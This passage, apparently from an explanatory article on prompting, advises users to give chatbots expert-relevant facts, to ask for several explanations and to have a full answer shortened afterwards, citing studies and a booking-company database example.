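The remedy with the best evidence is supplying the facts an expert would ask for, which helped GPT-4o in the comparisons by Malaviya and colleagues. The booking company could say how busy its database is at peak hours, whether all requests slow down, and what else runs at that time. Unlike the instruction "answer like an expert", these details give the model more information to reason about, although it may still ignore some of them.

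A user can also ask for several different explanations in one conversation. The story experiments suggest that this brings up less obvious ideas, though they didn't test advice. Asking for several is most useful to someone who can check the ideas, as the company could by looking at when its reports run.

Anyone who wants a short answer or a tidy list can ask for a full answer first and then have the model shorten or rearrange it. In tests by Tam and colleagues, most models lost little accuracy when they converted their answers this way, but the tests used small problems with one right answer. With advice, the user should check that the converted answer still includes the reasons.
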